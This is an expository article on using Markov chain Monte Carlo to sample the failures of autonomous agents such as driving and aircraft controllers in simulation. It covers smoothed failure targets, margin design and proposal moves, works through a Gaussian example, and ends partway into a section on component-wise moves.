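# Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling of an agent's failures in simulation

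## Disturbances, failures and the distribution of failing runs

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms that draw random samples from a probability distribution that is hard to sample directly. The algorithm takes a long random walk through the space of possible outcomes, and an accept-or-reject rule makes the time it spends in each region match that region's probability. Statisticians use MCMC mostly to fit models to data. Engineers also use it to test autonomous agents (driving software, aircraft collision avoidance, robot controllers). They run the agent in a simulator, subject it to random disturbances, and use a Markov chain to collect the disturbances that make it fail. Each kind of failure should then appear in the collection about as often as it would among failures in operation.

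A collection of sampled failures is useful because a well-built agent rarely fails, and it can often fail in more than one way. An engineer can examine the samples to find out what goes wrong, train the agent against them, or use them to design a faster way to estimate how often the agent fails. The samples are only as realistic as the assumed model of the disturbances.

### The simulator and its random inputs

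The agent under test follows a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. The simulator supplies the physics, the sensors and the other road users, and some of this is random. The disturbance sequence x lists every random input of one simulated run over its T time steps. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) test a car that approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Their disturbance at each step consists of six numbers: two errors in the pedestrian's perceived position, two in the perceived velocity, and the pedestrian's own acceleration in two directions. A run of T steps therefore has 6T random inputs. Because x contains all the randomness, the same policy and the same x always reproduce the same run, or rollout.

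The nominal distribution p(x) assigns a probability density to every disturbance sequence. According to Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, testers build it from expert knowledge or learn it from data. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach to test a commercial truck planner. Because real sensor noise is expensive to measure and specific to the hardware, the paper uses the worst noise that a sensor specification would allow. The error in another vehicle's perceived position is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance (lengthwise, it is 0.02 times the distance plus 1). This noise depends on the state of the simulation, but x can still hold unit Gaussians, which the simulator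 multiplies by the current standard deviation.

The last step is to determine whether the rollout failed. The margin m(x) measures how far the rollout stayed from failure, and the rollout fails when m(x) ≤ 0. For collisions, the margin is usually the miss distance, the closest approach between the agent and anything it might hit. As an example of a more complicated requirement, Corso and colleagues describe two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. At each instant the pair is safe if either separation is large enough, so one takes the larger of (horizontal separation − 500) and (vertical separation − 100). The margin is the smallest value of that quantity over the whole flight. In their survey, they call a margin built this way from a logical formula "robustness", and they warn that variables with large numerical ranges can dominate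 it unless the tester rescales them.

### The failure distribution

The failure distribution is the nominal distribution restricted to failing disturbance sequences and renormalised:

p(x | m(x) ≤ 0) = p(x) · 1{m(x) ≤ 0} / μ

The symbol 1{…} equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. A probability density has to integrate to one, which fixes the constant in the denominator:

μ = ∫ p(x) · 1{m(x) ≤ 0} dx

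This integral adds up the nominal probability of all failing sequences, so μ is the failure probability, the chance that a rollout under the nominal distribution fails. The failure distribution preserves the relative odds among failing sequences, so a failure that is ten times as likely as another in operation is also ten times as likely in the failure distribution.

Delecki and colleagues describe the same object in Bayesian terms. The nominal distribution is the prior, the observation is that the rollout failed, and the failure distribution is the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo therefore carries over directly from Bayesian statistics, where the normalising constant is also usually the one quantity that nobody can compute.

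A small example with exact answers makes this concrete. Let x consist of T = 100 independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and think of them as gusts that push a vehicle left or right. Write z for their sum divided by √T, which here is the sum divided by 10. The rollout fails when |z| ≥ 4, so the margin is

m(x) = 4 − |x₁ + … + x₁₀₀| / √100

The example has essentially no policy. Since z is a unit Gaussian, the failure probability is the area in the two tails beyond four standard deviations, μ ≈ 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. There are two failure modes, which are groups of failing sequences separated by safe or very unlikely ones. In one mode the gusts add up to at least +40, and in the other to −40 or less. By symmetry, each holds half of the failure distribution. Delecki and colleagues use a similar one-step example, in which a single unit Gaussian disturbance causes failure beyond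 5 in either direction. When the push is spread over a hundred steps, no single gust has to be unusual. In the positive mode the average value of z is 4.23, or about 0.42 standard deviations per gust.

One can sample this failure distribution exactly. The vector x consists of its overall drift, which z fixes, and 99 remaining dimensions of fluctuation around it. These two parts are independent under p(x), and failure depends only on z, so conditioning on failure moves z into the tails and leaves the distribution of the fluctuations unchanged. No realistic simulator separates this way, but the toy example provides a known answer for checking any sampler.

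### Direct Monte Carlo

The simplest way to sample failures is to draw disturbance sequences from p(x), run each one, and keep those that fail. The sequences kept follow the failure distribution exactly. This is a special case of rejection sampling, which Wang (2026) describes in general form in *Computer Intensive Statistics*. To sample from a density f using draws from another density g, find a constant M such that f(x) ≤ M·g(x) everywhere, and accept each draw with probability f(x) / (M·g(x)). The accepted draws have density f and make up a fraction 1/M of all draws on average. Here g is the nominal distribution and f is the failure distribution. Their ratio f(x)/g(x) is 1/μ on failing sequences and zero on safe ones, so setting M = 1/μ accepts every failure and rejects every safe rollout.

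By the same calculation, a tester needs 1/μ rollouts on average to see one failure. That is about 16,000 in the running example, but the number varies widely, and a tester who runs 16,000 still has a 36% chance of seeing no failure. Estimating μ takes more rollouts. The natural estimate is the fraction of N rollouts that fail, and its standard error relative to μ is about 1/√(Nμ). A relative error of 10% therefore requires around a hundred failures, or 1.6 million rollouts in this example. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that failure probabilities near 10⁻⁹ may require billions of rollouts.

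Whether this matters depends on the agent. Warner and colleagues ran direct Monte Carlo on a scenario in which another vehicle cuts in ahead of a truck. With the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple textbook formula for following traffic, controlling the truck, 40.1% of rollouts ended in collision, so direct Monte Carlo was enough. With the commercial planner in control, 2,000 rollouts took 26 hours and produced no collision. Zero failures in 2,000 independent runs rules out only failure probabilities above about 0.0015, at 95% confidence. At the same speed, an agent with the running example's μ would yield one failure every eight or nine days, and the 10% estimate would take more than two years.

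### One failure, the likeliest failure, or all of them

Much of the literature on testing in simulation has aims other than sampling the distribution of failing runs. Corso and colleagues define three tasks: falsification, which looks for any x whose rollout fails; most-likely-failure analysis, which looks for the failing x with the highest p(x); and estimation of μ. The first two are searches that can stop at one good answer. Delecki and colleagues object, in their 2023 and 2024 papers, that such methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. This happens because a second failure of another kind adds nothing to a search's score once it has found the best point.

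Adaptive stress testing is the best-known method of searching for the most likely failure. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) states the task as maximising the probability of a trajectory, subject to the trajectory ending in a failure state. The task is usually solved by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), in which a learner separate from the agent under test chooses the disturbances step by step. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) has the simulator return the likelihood of each chosen disturbance and whether a failure has occurred, and the reward combines the two. In the version that Warner and colleagues used, the learner receives a reward of log p for its disturbance at every step. If the run ends without a collision, it also receives a fixed penalty α and a further penalty proportional to the miss distance.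 The log-probabilities add up to log p(x), so the most likely failure has the highest total reward only if the penalties are large enough. In the running example, the sequence with no gusts has a log-density 8 units higher than that of the most likely failing sequence, so if α were the only penalty and were less than 8, the learner would maximise its reward by leaving the vehicle undisturbed.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The results went to the development team and contributed to the system's certification case. The method may be enough for a team that wants concrete bugs to fix.

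The most likely failure is a poor guide to what failures usually look like, though, as the running example shows. Under p(x), a sequence's density depends only on its squared length, the sum of the squares of its 100 entries, and is higher for shorter sequences. The most likely failure is therefore the shortest sequence that sums to 40, which pushes by exactly 0.4 at every step and has a squared length of 100 × 0.16 = 16. A typical failure has a similar average push, but it also has the ordinary random fluctuations in the other 99 dimensions. These fluctuations add 99 to the squared length on average and the push adds about 18, for a total near 117.

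| Sequence | Average push per step | Squared length | Steps that push the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | about 0 | about 100 | about half |
| Typical failure, positive mode | 0.42 | about 117 | about one in three |
| Most likely failure, positive mode | 0.40 | 16 | none |

The most likely failing sequence has a density about e⁵⁰ times that of a typical one, and far higher than that of an ordinary safe run. In practice, a sampler will never produce anything like it, because the probability that a failing sequence has a squared length below 20 is less than 10⁻⁴⁹. Density is probability per unit of volume, and in 100 dimensions there is almost no volume near the shortest sequences. An engineer who looked only at the most likely failure would see a steady bias, as if from a miscalibrated sensor, but a typical failure looks like ordinary noise with a slight bias towards failure,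 and a third of its gusts push the vehicle back towards safety.

The average of many failures from the positive mode is a push of 0.42 at every step, almost the same as the most likely failure, which the search finds. The search doesn't show the variation around that average. Because it returns only one failure, it also leaves out the negative mode, which is equally likely.

The two aims are opposite ends of a scale. Wang notes that a Markov chain samples the whole of its target, and that raising the target density to a power β concentrates the samples around its peaks as β grows. Simulated annealing, a classic optimisation method, increases β during the run. In the running example, failures have a squared length near 117 at β = 1 and about 26 at β = 10, and only the two shortest sequences remain as β tends to infinity.

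Approximate solvers can also miss the likeliest failure. Warner and colleagues trained adaptive stress testing on the commercial truck planner and compared it with a sampler built on a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network. In evaluation, 94.6% of the stress-testing rollouts ended in collision, against 3.1% for the diffusion sampler. But the average log-probability was about −2,870 for stress testing and −1,491 for the diffusion sampler, so the method designed to find the likeliest failure found far less likely ones. It was also prone to mode collapse, with all its failures following a single pattern. Warner and colleagues could run only a limited search over the learner's settings, and those settings changed the log-probability by thousands, so tuning may explain part of the gap. The two percentages are failure shares, the fraction of each method's output that fails, and can't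 be used to estimate μ. The same planner had no collisions in 2,000 nominal rollouts.

### A Markov chain with the failure distribution as its target

Direct Monte Carlo starts every rollout afresh and records failures without using them to find others. A Markov chain starts from a failing sequence and modifies it, on the reasoning that a small change to a failure often gives another failure. The modifications must be made so that the chain visits failures in the right proportions. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, developed in 1953 and 1970, does this with one rule.

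Write π(x) for the failure distribution. At each step the chain stands at some x and draws a candidate x′ from a density g(x′ | x) of the tester's choosing, for instance x plus a little Gaussian noise. It moves to x′ with probability a(x, x′) and otherwise stays at x, which then counts once more in the output. To find the right a, imagine a huge crowd of chains whose positions already follow π. In one step, the flow of chains from x to x′ is

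π(x) · g(x′ | x) · a(x, x′)

If this equals the flow from x′ back to x, for every pair of points, then the crowd as a whole does not change and π is preserved. This condition is detailed balance. The following choice satisfies it:

a(x, x′) = min{ 1, π(x′) g(x | x′) / [π(x) g(x′ | x)] }

Multiplying out confirms this, because the flow from x to x′ is the smaller of π(x) g(x′ | x) and π(x′) g(x | x′), which stays the same when x and x′ are swapped.

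The rule uses π only through the ratio π(x′)/π(x). Both densities have the normalizing constant μ in the denominator, so it cancels, and the chain can sample the failure distribution even though μ is unknown. Each step runs one rollout with the candidate, rejects the candidate if the rollout is safe, and otherwise accepts it with probability min{1, p(x′) g(x | x′) / [p(x) g(x′ | x)]}. When g is symmetric, as with added Gaussian noise, the two g terms also cancel. In the running example, a chain at a failure with squared length 117 would then always accept a failing candidate with squared length 115, and would accept one with squared length 119 with probability e⁻¹, or 37%.

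The cancellation also means the chain's output contains no estimate of μ. Every sample is a failing run, whether the agent fails once in a hundred runs or once in a billion. Estimating μ requires another method, such as importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution and corrects with weights.

Detailed balance guarantees that a chain stays at π once it gets there, but not that it gets there quickly. Testers therefore discard an initial stretch of the output, called the burn-in, which in one of Wang's worked examples is the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps. A chain that starts from a failure found by direct Monte Carlo needs no burn-in, because its first state is already an exact draw, but finding that failure takes 1/μ rollouts on average. The chain must also be able to reach every part of the target. Wang gives the example of a target spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to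 1 and from 2 to 3, with candidates at most one unit away, where the chain stays forever in the interval where it began. The two modes of the running example can cause a similar problem. To move between them, a chain would have to jump from a sum of +40 to a sum of −40 in one step, because it rejects every safe sequence in between. Gaussian noise makes such a jump possible in principle, but with small steps it is too unlikely to happen in practice. One way to open a path between the modes is to smooth the target by replacing the hard failure condition with a gradual penalty.

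Successive states of a chain also resemble each other, and N of them tell the tester less than N independent draws would. The measure of resemblance is the autocorrelation ρ(k), the correlation between some quantity computed from a state and the same quantity k steps later. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate the average of that quantity equally well:

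N_eff = N / (1 + 2 [ρ(1) + ρ(2) + ρ(3) + …])

If the correlation shrinks by a constant factor ρ at each step, this simplifies to N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Wang applies the formula to 10,000 steps of a chain on a pair of correlated Gaussians. With a one-step autocorrelation of 0.078, the chain is equivalent to about 8,500 independent draws, and with 0.979, to about 105. The effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated as well as on the chain. In the running example, a chain that never leaves the positive mode may have a high effective sample size for squared length even though it has missed half of all failures.

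Each step of the chain takes one rollout, so effective sample size can be used to compare the chain with direct Monte Carlo. The chain needs (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) rollouts for each effectively independent failure, and direct sampling needs 1/μ. In the running example, the two methods need the same number of rollouts when the one-step autocorrelation is about 0.9999. At 0.999, which most statisticians would consider very poor, a chain that reached both modes would still produce an independent failure about every 2,000 rollouts, an eighth of the number direct sampling needs.

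## Turning the failure condition into a density a chain can follow

The failure distribution gives every safe sequence a density of zero, so a chain that starts on one has no usable acceptance ratio, because the denominator is zero. If the tester let the chain move freely among safe sequences, it would reach a failure only by chance, after roughly 1/μ rollouts. The density is zero for a miss of ten centimetres and for a miss of fifty metres, so it can't guide the chain towards a failure.

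Gradients don't help with the exact target either. Some samplers use the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, but Delecki and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that this direction is undefined wherever the run is safe. Among failing sequences, the gradient is that of log p(x) alone, so it contains no information about how close the threshold is. In the running example it equals −x, so following it shrinks every gust and moves the sum from +40 back towards safety.

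Testers therefore replace the hard condition 1{m(x) ≤ 0} with a weight w(x) that shrinks gradually as the margin grows. The chain then samples a smoothed target:

p̃(x) ∝ p(x) · w(x)

The density's normalising constant cancels in the acceptance ratio as before. The chain can now start anywhere, and it favours candidates that come closer to failure, but some of the samples it produces are safe rather than failures.

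### Four replacements

In their 2023 paper, Delecki and colleagues multiply the nominal density by a Gaussian in the distance to failure, with mean zero and a small variance ε. Writing [m]₊ for the larger of m and 0, the weight is

w = exp(−[m]₊² / 2ε)

Clipping the distance at zero is essential. Delecki and colleagues state that the smoothing changes the density in the failure region only by a constant, which holds if the distance is zero for every failing run. Squaring a signed margin instead would penalise severe failures. With ε = 0.01, for example, a failing run with a margin of −0.5 would get a weight of about four in a million. Chakraborty, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling*, include the clipping explicitly in the formula and call the variance R.

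The 2024 paper by Delecki and colleagues uses a logistic curve of width β, which rises from zero for very safe runs to one for severe failures:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(m/β))

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, a method for finding and repairing robot failures, work with a cost J that is high when things go badly. A run fails when its cost reaches a threshold J\*, so the margin is m = J\* − J. Their weight is a clipped exponential:

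w = exp(−[J\* − J]₊)

An earlier paper from the same group has no threshold in its target at all. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, weight each sequence by

w = exp(J)

Up to a constant factor this is exp(−m), which keeps growing as failures get worse.

### Which targets keep the proportions among failures

If w is constant across all failing sequences, the smoothed target is proportional to p(x) there. Discarding the safe samples then leaves exact draws from the failure distribution at any level of smoothing, provided the chain has mixed. The Gaussian penalty on [m]₊ meets this condition. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that their smoothed target converges to the failure distribution as R tends to zero, but a tester who discards safe samples doesn't need that limit.

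The clipped exponential passes too if [·]₊ is an ordinary clip at zero. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) uses that form, with an adjustable steepness in front of the bracket. In RADIUM, however, Dawson and colleagues define the bracket as an exponential linear unit, which equals u for positive u and, in its standard form, eᵘ − 1 for negative u. This makes the slope continuous at the threshold, but deep in the failure region the unit approaches −1 and the weight approaches e, so severe failures get up to 2.7 times the weight of borderline ones. In one of their theorems, Dawson and colleagues replace the unit with an ordinary clip to simplify the analysis.

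A factor of at most e is mild, but if a tester multiplies the whole bracket by a steepness k, the bound becomes eᵏ. With k = 10 in the running example, the chain's target density is highest among failures at |z| ≈ 4.75, whereas the failure distribution is densest at the threshold of 4. Multiplying only the margin inside the bracket by k keeps the bound at e.

The logistic weight rises from ½ at the threshold towards 1, so it favours severe failures over borderline ones by at most a factor of two. In *Hamiltonian MCMC methods for estimating rare events probabilities in high-dimensional problems*, Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht (2020) deliberately accept a larger distortion. They shift the logistic curve into the failure region until its value at the threshold is 0.1. This draws more samples past the threshold but favours severe failures by up to a factor of ten.

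| Target | Weight at the threshold | Weight deep in failure | What recovers the failure distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian penalty on [m]₊ | 1 | 1 | discarding safe samples |
| Logistic curve | ½ | approaches 1 | discarding, then reweighting by up to 2 |
| Clipped exponential, ordinary clip | 1 | 1 | discarding safe samples |
| Clipped exponential, exponential linear unit | 1 | approaches e | discarding, then reweighting by up to e |
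| Unclipped exponential of −m | 1 | no upper limit | discarding, then reweighting without a bound |

The reweighting counts each failing sample in proportion to 1/w(x), which cancels the distortion. Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht do this for Gaussian disturbances, and Eshra, Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht (2024), in *A direct importance sampling-based framework for rare event uncertainty quantification*, extend the approach to nominal distributions that can't be converted to Gaussians. The same approach works for difficult targets in general. According to *Some aspects of robustness in modern Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025), a well-chosen amount of smoothing should require only a small correction and increase the variance only slightly.

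For the unclipped exponential, the correction can be large. If J = k|z| in the running example, the target has one hump near +k and another near −k, because multiplying a unit Gaussian by exp(kz) moves its centre to k. With k = 4, half the samples fail, but 32% of those failures lie beyond |z| = 5, against 0.9% in the failure distribution. Reweighting is still practical here, since 100 independent failing samples are worth about 36 draws from the failure distribution. With k = 10, nearly every sample fails, but at values of |z| around 10, which the nominal distribution reaches about once in 10²³ runs. Reweighting would then need some 200 million independent samples to match a single draw from the failure distribution.

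Dawson and Fan aim for failures that are both severe and plausible, rather than presenting their target as the failure distribution, and they call the sum J + log p the "risk-adjusted cost". That is a reasonable aim for a team deciding what to fix first, but the target then depends on the units of J, because one extra unit of cost offsets a factor of e in probability. The cost also has to grow slowly enough for the density to have a finite integral. With J = z² in the running example, the weight grows faster than the Gaussian tail decays, so the integral is infinite. The clipped forms need no scale of severity, since they use the margin of a failing run only to establish that it failed.

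### How steep to make the penalty

In the running example, we can calculate the failure share of the target p(x)·exp(−k[m(x)]₊) exactly. Smoothing affects only z, so the calculation reduces to a one-dimensional integral.

| Steepness k | Failure share | Density midway between the modes, relative to the peak | Chance of accepting a retreat from the threshold to \|z\| = 3.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 100% |
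| 4 | 16% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 97% |
| 10 | 59% | 10⁻¹⁴ | 22% |
| 20 | 79% | 5 × 10⁻³² | 2% |

The failure share depends on how steep the penalty is relative to the nominal log-density. Near the threshold, for each unit of z towards safety, the nominal log-density rises by about 4 and the penalty subtracts k. If k is below 4, the target peaks among safe runs, at |z| = k. If k is above 4, the target peaks at the threshold and the failure share is roughly 1 − 4/k, so a 90% share requires a k of a little over 40. Rarer failures need steeper penalties because the nominal log-density is steeper at their thresholds. If the threshold were at |z| = 6.1, where μ is about 10⁻⁹, the nominal slope there would be 6.1.

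The other two columns show why a large k makes sampling harder. Adding independent noise of standard deviation σ to every gust also moves z by a typical amount σ. At k = 20, a candidate that retreats by 0.25 from the threshold has a 2% chance of acceptance, so σ must be small, but the other 99 dimensions vary on a scale of one and need many small steps to explore. Samplers with gradients have a related difficulty, because they extrapolate the local slope over a whole step. At k = 20 the net slope is 16 towards failure just short of the threshold and 4 towards safety just past it, so a long step across the threshold relies on a slope that no longer applies where it lands. A larger k also deepens the gap between the modes. At k = 1 the chain crosses the gap easily but almost none of its samples fail, and at k = 10 most samples fail but the chain will practically never cross in small steps.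 One way round this is to steepen the target gradually, as Sinha and colleagues do until a preset share of samples fails.

Dawson and Fan prove that a gradient sampler converges in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the dimension. The proof requires the slope of the cost to change more slowly than the slope of the nominal log-density does far from its centre, and the permitted step size shrinks as the two rates approach each other. For unit Gaussian disturbances, the cost's slope must change at a rate below 1. In the running example, a Gaussian penalty with ε = 0.01 has a rate of 100, so the guarantee covers much smoother targets than testers tend to use.

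The recommended widths vary widely. Delecki and colleagues (2023) found that ε between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well. In the running example, those two values would give failure shares of 57% and 15%, respectively. Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht advise a range equivalent to k between about 2 and 18 on their rescaled margin. They use the gentle end when there are several failure modes, and steeper settings when failures are very rare or the problem has many dimensions. Delecki and colleagues (2024) use β between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², equivalent to k of 100 or more. Their chain draws each candidate afresh from a learned distribution and uses no gradient, so a steep penalty doesn't restrict its step size. The units of the margin also differ between these papers, and none of the numbers carries over directly to another simulator.

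In a two-dimensional test with a failure probability near 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller R concentrated the samples near the failure boundary and made the later importance-sampling estimate less variable. However, *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) warns that too sharp a curve makes the target nearly discontinuous and can destabilise a method that adapts to it, particularly when there are several failure modes.

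A sharp target also makes one way of estimating μ unreliable. For targets with weight 1 throughout the failure region, the failure probability μ equals the failure share times the normalising constant of the smoothed target. At k = 4, for example, 16% of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that constant from the chain's own samples by averaging 1/w and inverting the result. The estimate was unstable at small R because a few samples far from failure have very large values of 1/w and dominate the average.

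### Designing the margin

For the two targets that need no reweighting, correctness depends only on the sign of the margin. A tester can change the margin of safe runs in any way that keeps its sign, and the failing samples will still follow the failure distribution once the chain has mixed, though the change affects how long mixing takes.

When the margin is a miss distance, the tester has to subtract the distance that counts as contact. If the simulator measures from centre to centre and the tester skips this step, colliding runs keep a positive margin and the target penalises them unequally.

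The margin for the two aircraft followed the robustness rules of temporal logic, which also cover requirements about order and timing. The rules turn "always" into a minimum over time and "eventually" into a maximum over time. "And" becomes a minimum over the conditions it joins, "or" becomes a maximum over them, and "not" reverses the sign. Suppose a car must always keep clear of other traffic and eventually leave a junction. Its margin is the smaller of its least clearance during the run and its greatest distance past the exit.

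With such a formula, one quantity at one moment usually sets the whole margin. If the closest approach comes at step 40, the disturbances after step 40 have no effect on the margin until a change makes some other moment the closest, and the gradient then jumps. A soft minimum spreads the influence over several moments. For distances d₁ to d_T and a sharpness c, it is

−(1/c) · log(exp(−c·d₁) + … + exp(−c·d_T))

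The soft minimum never exceeds the true minimum and is at most log(T)/c below it. Every failing run therefore has a softened margin of zero or less and keeps its weight of 1, so the method stays exact if the tester uses the true minimum to decide which samples to keep. A soft maximum can exceed the true maximum, so it can give a failing run a positive margin. Subtracting log(n)/c, where n is the number of terms, corrects this.

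The margin's scale matters because k has units. If k = 10 per metre, a rollout that misses by 20 metres has 22,000 times the weight of one that misses by 21, so the chain will almost never accept even a small move away from failure. It then behaves like an optimiser and heads for the nearest failure. With k = 10 per kilometre, the penalty has little effect and the output resembles nominal runs. RADIUM's final target has no steepness setting, so the scale of J determines the steepness. Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht divide the margin by a constant so that one range of settings can work for many problems. A batch of nominal rollouts gives a first estimate of the scale. In the running example, the margin has a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

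A flat margin is worse than a badly scaled one because no choice of k can fix it. If the simulator returns only 1 for safe and 0 for failed, all safe sequences have the same weight, and a chain that starts among them has to find its first failure by luck. This is true even with k = 9.7, which would give the running example a failure share of 50% under the smoothed target. The same problem occurs in part of the space when a sensor's range caps the reported distance. Flatness inside the failure region is harmless, and the exact targets require it.

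A yes-or-no requirement often has a graded quantity behind it. Dawson and colleagues test whether a swarm of drones stays connected by radio, using a number from graph theory (the second eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian) that approaches zero as the network comes close to splitting. A graded margin can still be a poor measure of danger. A car that stops one metre from a pedestrian has a smaller miss distance than a car that speeds past at three metres, although the second may be closer to a serious accident. If miss distance is the margin, the smoothed target puts extra weight on harmless stops, and the chain may spend many rollouts on them.

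### Sampling disturbances instead of states

A tester could instead try to sample the trajectory of states directly, meaning the simulator's sequence of positions and speeds. Methods of this kind usually assume that the current state contains everything that influences the next one. Many agents violate that assumption because they remember past observations. Delecki and colleagues (2023) test a lunar lander with noisy sensors. Its policy acts on an estimate from an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines noisy measurements over time to estimate a state. Two landers in the same physical state can act differently because their filters have processed different readings.

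Sampling x avoids the problem. Each candidate is a full list of sensor errors, and the rollout runs the filter and the policy from the beginning, so any memory the agent has develops as it would in operation. To run the chain, the tester needs only p(x), which is already specified, and the margin at the end of each rollout.

Working with states would also be difficult in this example because the lander's physical state has six numbers per step, while its only randomness is noise in three measurements. Over a long run, most state trajectories are therefore impossible, and a small random change to a possible one would almost certainly break the simulator's laws of motion. Working in disturbance space avoids this problem because every candidate corresponds to a run that could happen.

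A change to the first disturbance alters everything after it, so the margin can be far more sensitive to early entries of x than to late ones, and a step size that suits one end of the run may not suit the other. Discrete events can also make the margin jump. If another driver changes lanes whenever a Gaussian input exceeds some value, a tiny change in that input can turn a wide miss into a collision. Dawson and Fan point out that gradient samplers remain valid when such jumps occupy a negligible part of the space, but that large jumps can slow them in practice. Smoothing the failure condition does not remove these jumps, because they arise inside the simulator before it computes the margin.

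## Samplers that need only simulation runs

Many simulators can't supply useful gradients because they contain sudden jumps or run on code that can't be differentiated. Markov chains that use only the margin of each rollout still work on these simulators. The chains differ in how they generate candidates. A good candidate is as different as possible from the current failure but still fails.

### Random-walk Metropolis

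The simplest chain adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of x. Dawson and Fan use it as the gradient-free option in their failure search. One of their test problems, a drone swarm in wind, has 1,280 random inputs.

This move tends to propose less likely sequences, because the noise adds Tσ² to a sequence's squared length on average, which lowers log p(x) by Tσ²/2. With σ = 0.2, the drop is 2 units for 100 gusts and 20 units for 1,000. In the running example, a chain at a failure with the average value z = 4.23 accepts about 26% of such candidates when T = 100 and about 0.1% when T = 1,000. To keep the acceptance rate steady, the tester has to shrink σ in proportion to 1/√T, and the number of steps the chain needs then grows in proportion to T. For smooth targets with many independent entries, the best acceptance rate is 23.4%. *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*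 (Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues, 2015) reports that each step at that rate is worth about 0.331/T independent draws. For T = 100, that means about 300 steps per draw.

Hard edges in the target can make the scaling worse. Neal, Roberts and Yuen (2012), in *Optimal scaling of random walk Metropolis algorithms with discontinuous target densities*, studied targets that confine each of d independent entries to the interval from 0 to 1. For these targets, the step size has to shrink as 1/d, the number of steps grows as d², and the best acceptance rate is e⁻², or 13.5%. A candidate is rejected if any entry leaves its interval, and larger steps put too many entries within reach of an edge. A bad start can also leave the chain stuck, since the acceptance probability is below 10⁻³⁰ when 100 entries all start extremely close to an edge.

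This result requires every entry to have its own hard limit. In the running example, the hard limit applies only to the sum of the gusts, and a step of size σ moves z by about σ whatever T is, so the ordinary scaling applies. Neal and colleagues note that targets with a spherical constraint also keep the 1/√d step and the 23.4% rate. The worse scaling can arise when each disturbance has hard limits, such as a sensor error distributed uniformly between two bounds. A tester can address this by converting each bounded disturbance to an unbounded one before sampling, or by changing only a few entries at a time. For targets on the unit cube, Neal and colleagues prove that updating a fraction c of the entries makes the chain 1/c times as fast per step, so changing all of them at once is the slowest choice.

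### Moves that leave the nominal distribution unchanged

A better candidate already follows the nominal distribution, so that the acceptance rule has only the failure condition left to check. Suppose the candidate density g satisfies detailed balance with respect to p:

p(x) g(x′ | x) = p(x′) g(x | x′)

The Metropolis–Hastings rule rejects every safe candidate. For a failing one, the balance condition makes the numerator and denominator of the ratio equal, so the acceptance probability is

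min{1, p(x′) g(x | x′) / [p(x) g(x′ | x)]} = 1

The chain accepts the candidate if it still fails and rejects it otherwise. For a smoothed target with weight w, the same cancellation gives an acceptance probability of min{1, w(x′)/w(x)}. In both cases the tester must be able to generate the moves but never has to evaluate p(x).

For Gaussian disturbances, the standard move of this kind is the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson move, which takes its name from a numerical scheme for differential equations:

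x′ = √(1 − β²) · x + β · ξ

Here ξ is a fresh draw from the nominal distribution and β, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. The move shrinks x slightly before adding noise, so the squared length stays the same on average. If x follows p, then x and x′ are jointly Gaussian with equal variances and a correlation of √(1 − β²). Swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, which is the balance condition above. The move also handles disturbances that are correlated in time, such as persistent gusts, if ξ has the same correlations.

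Cotter, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *MCMC Methods for Functions*, developed the Crank–Nicolson move for unknown functions that a computer represents on a grid, such as the starting state of a fluid. As they refined the grid, the random walk needed smaller steps to keep its acceptance rate, but the Crank–Nicolson move kept the same rate at the same β. Halving the time step of a wind model, which doubles T, is like refining the grid.

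In the running example, the move turns z into √(1 − β²) · z plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation β, which does not depend on T. Starting from z = 4.23, a step with β = 0.2 gives an expected value of 4.14, and the candidate fails 76% of the time. With β = 0.5, the expected value is 3.66 and 25% of candidates fail. Averaged over all failures as starting points, the rates are 67% and 26%.

The chain does not reach the other failure mode with either step size. To reach it with β = 0.5, a candidate would have to land more than 15 standard deviations from its expected value, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵³. Reversing the sign of every gust also preserves the nominal distribution, and here it turns every failure into one of the opposite mode, but few real agents have failures this symmetric.

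The acceptance rate does not depend on T because failure depends on a single combination of the gusts. If a failure required ten independent conditions like this one to hold, the chain would accept only about 6% of its candidates (0.76¹⁰) at β = 0.2.

### The component-wise move and the choice of step size

Au and Beck introduced a similar move for studying structural failure in 2001, as part of subset simulation, a method that approaches a rare failure through a series of easier thresholds. According to *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011), they did so because, in many dimensions, the original Metropolis algorithm produced a chain whose successive states were very highly correlated.

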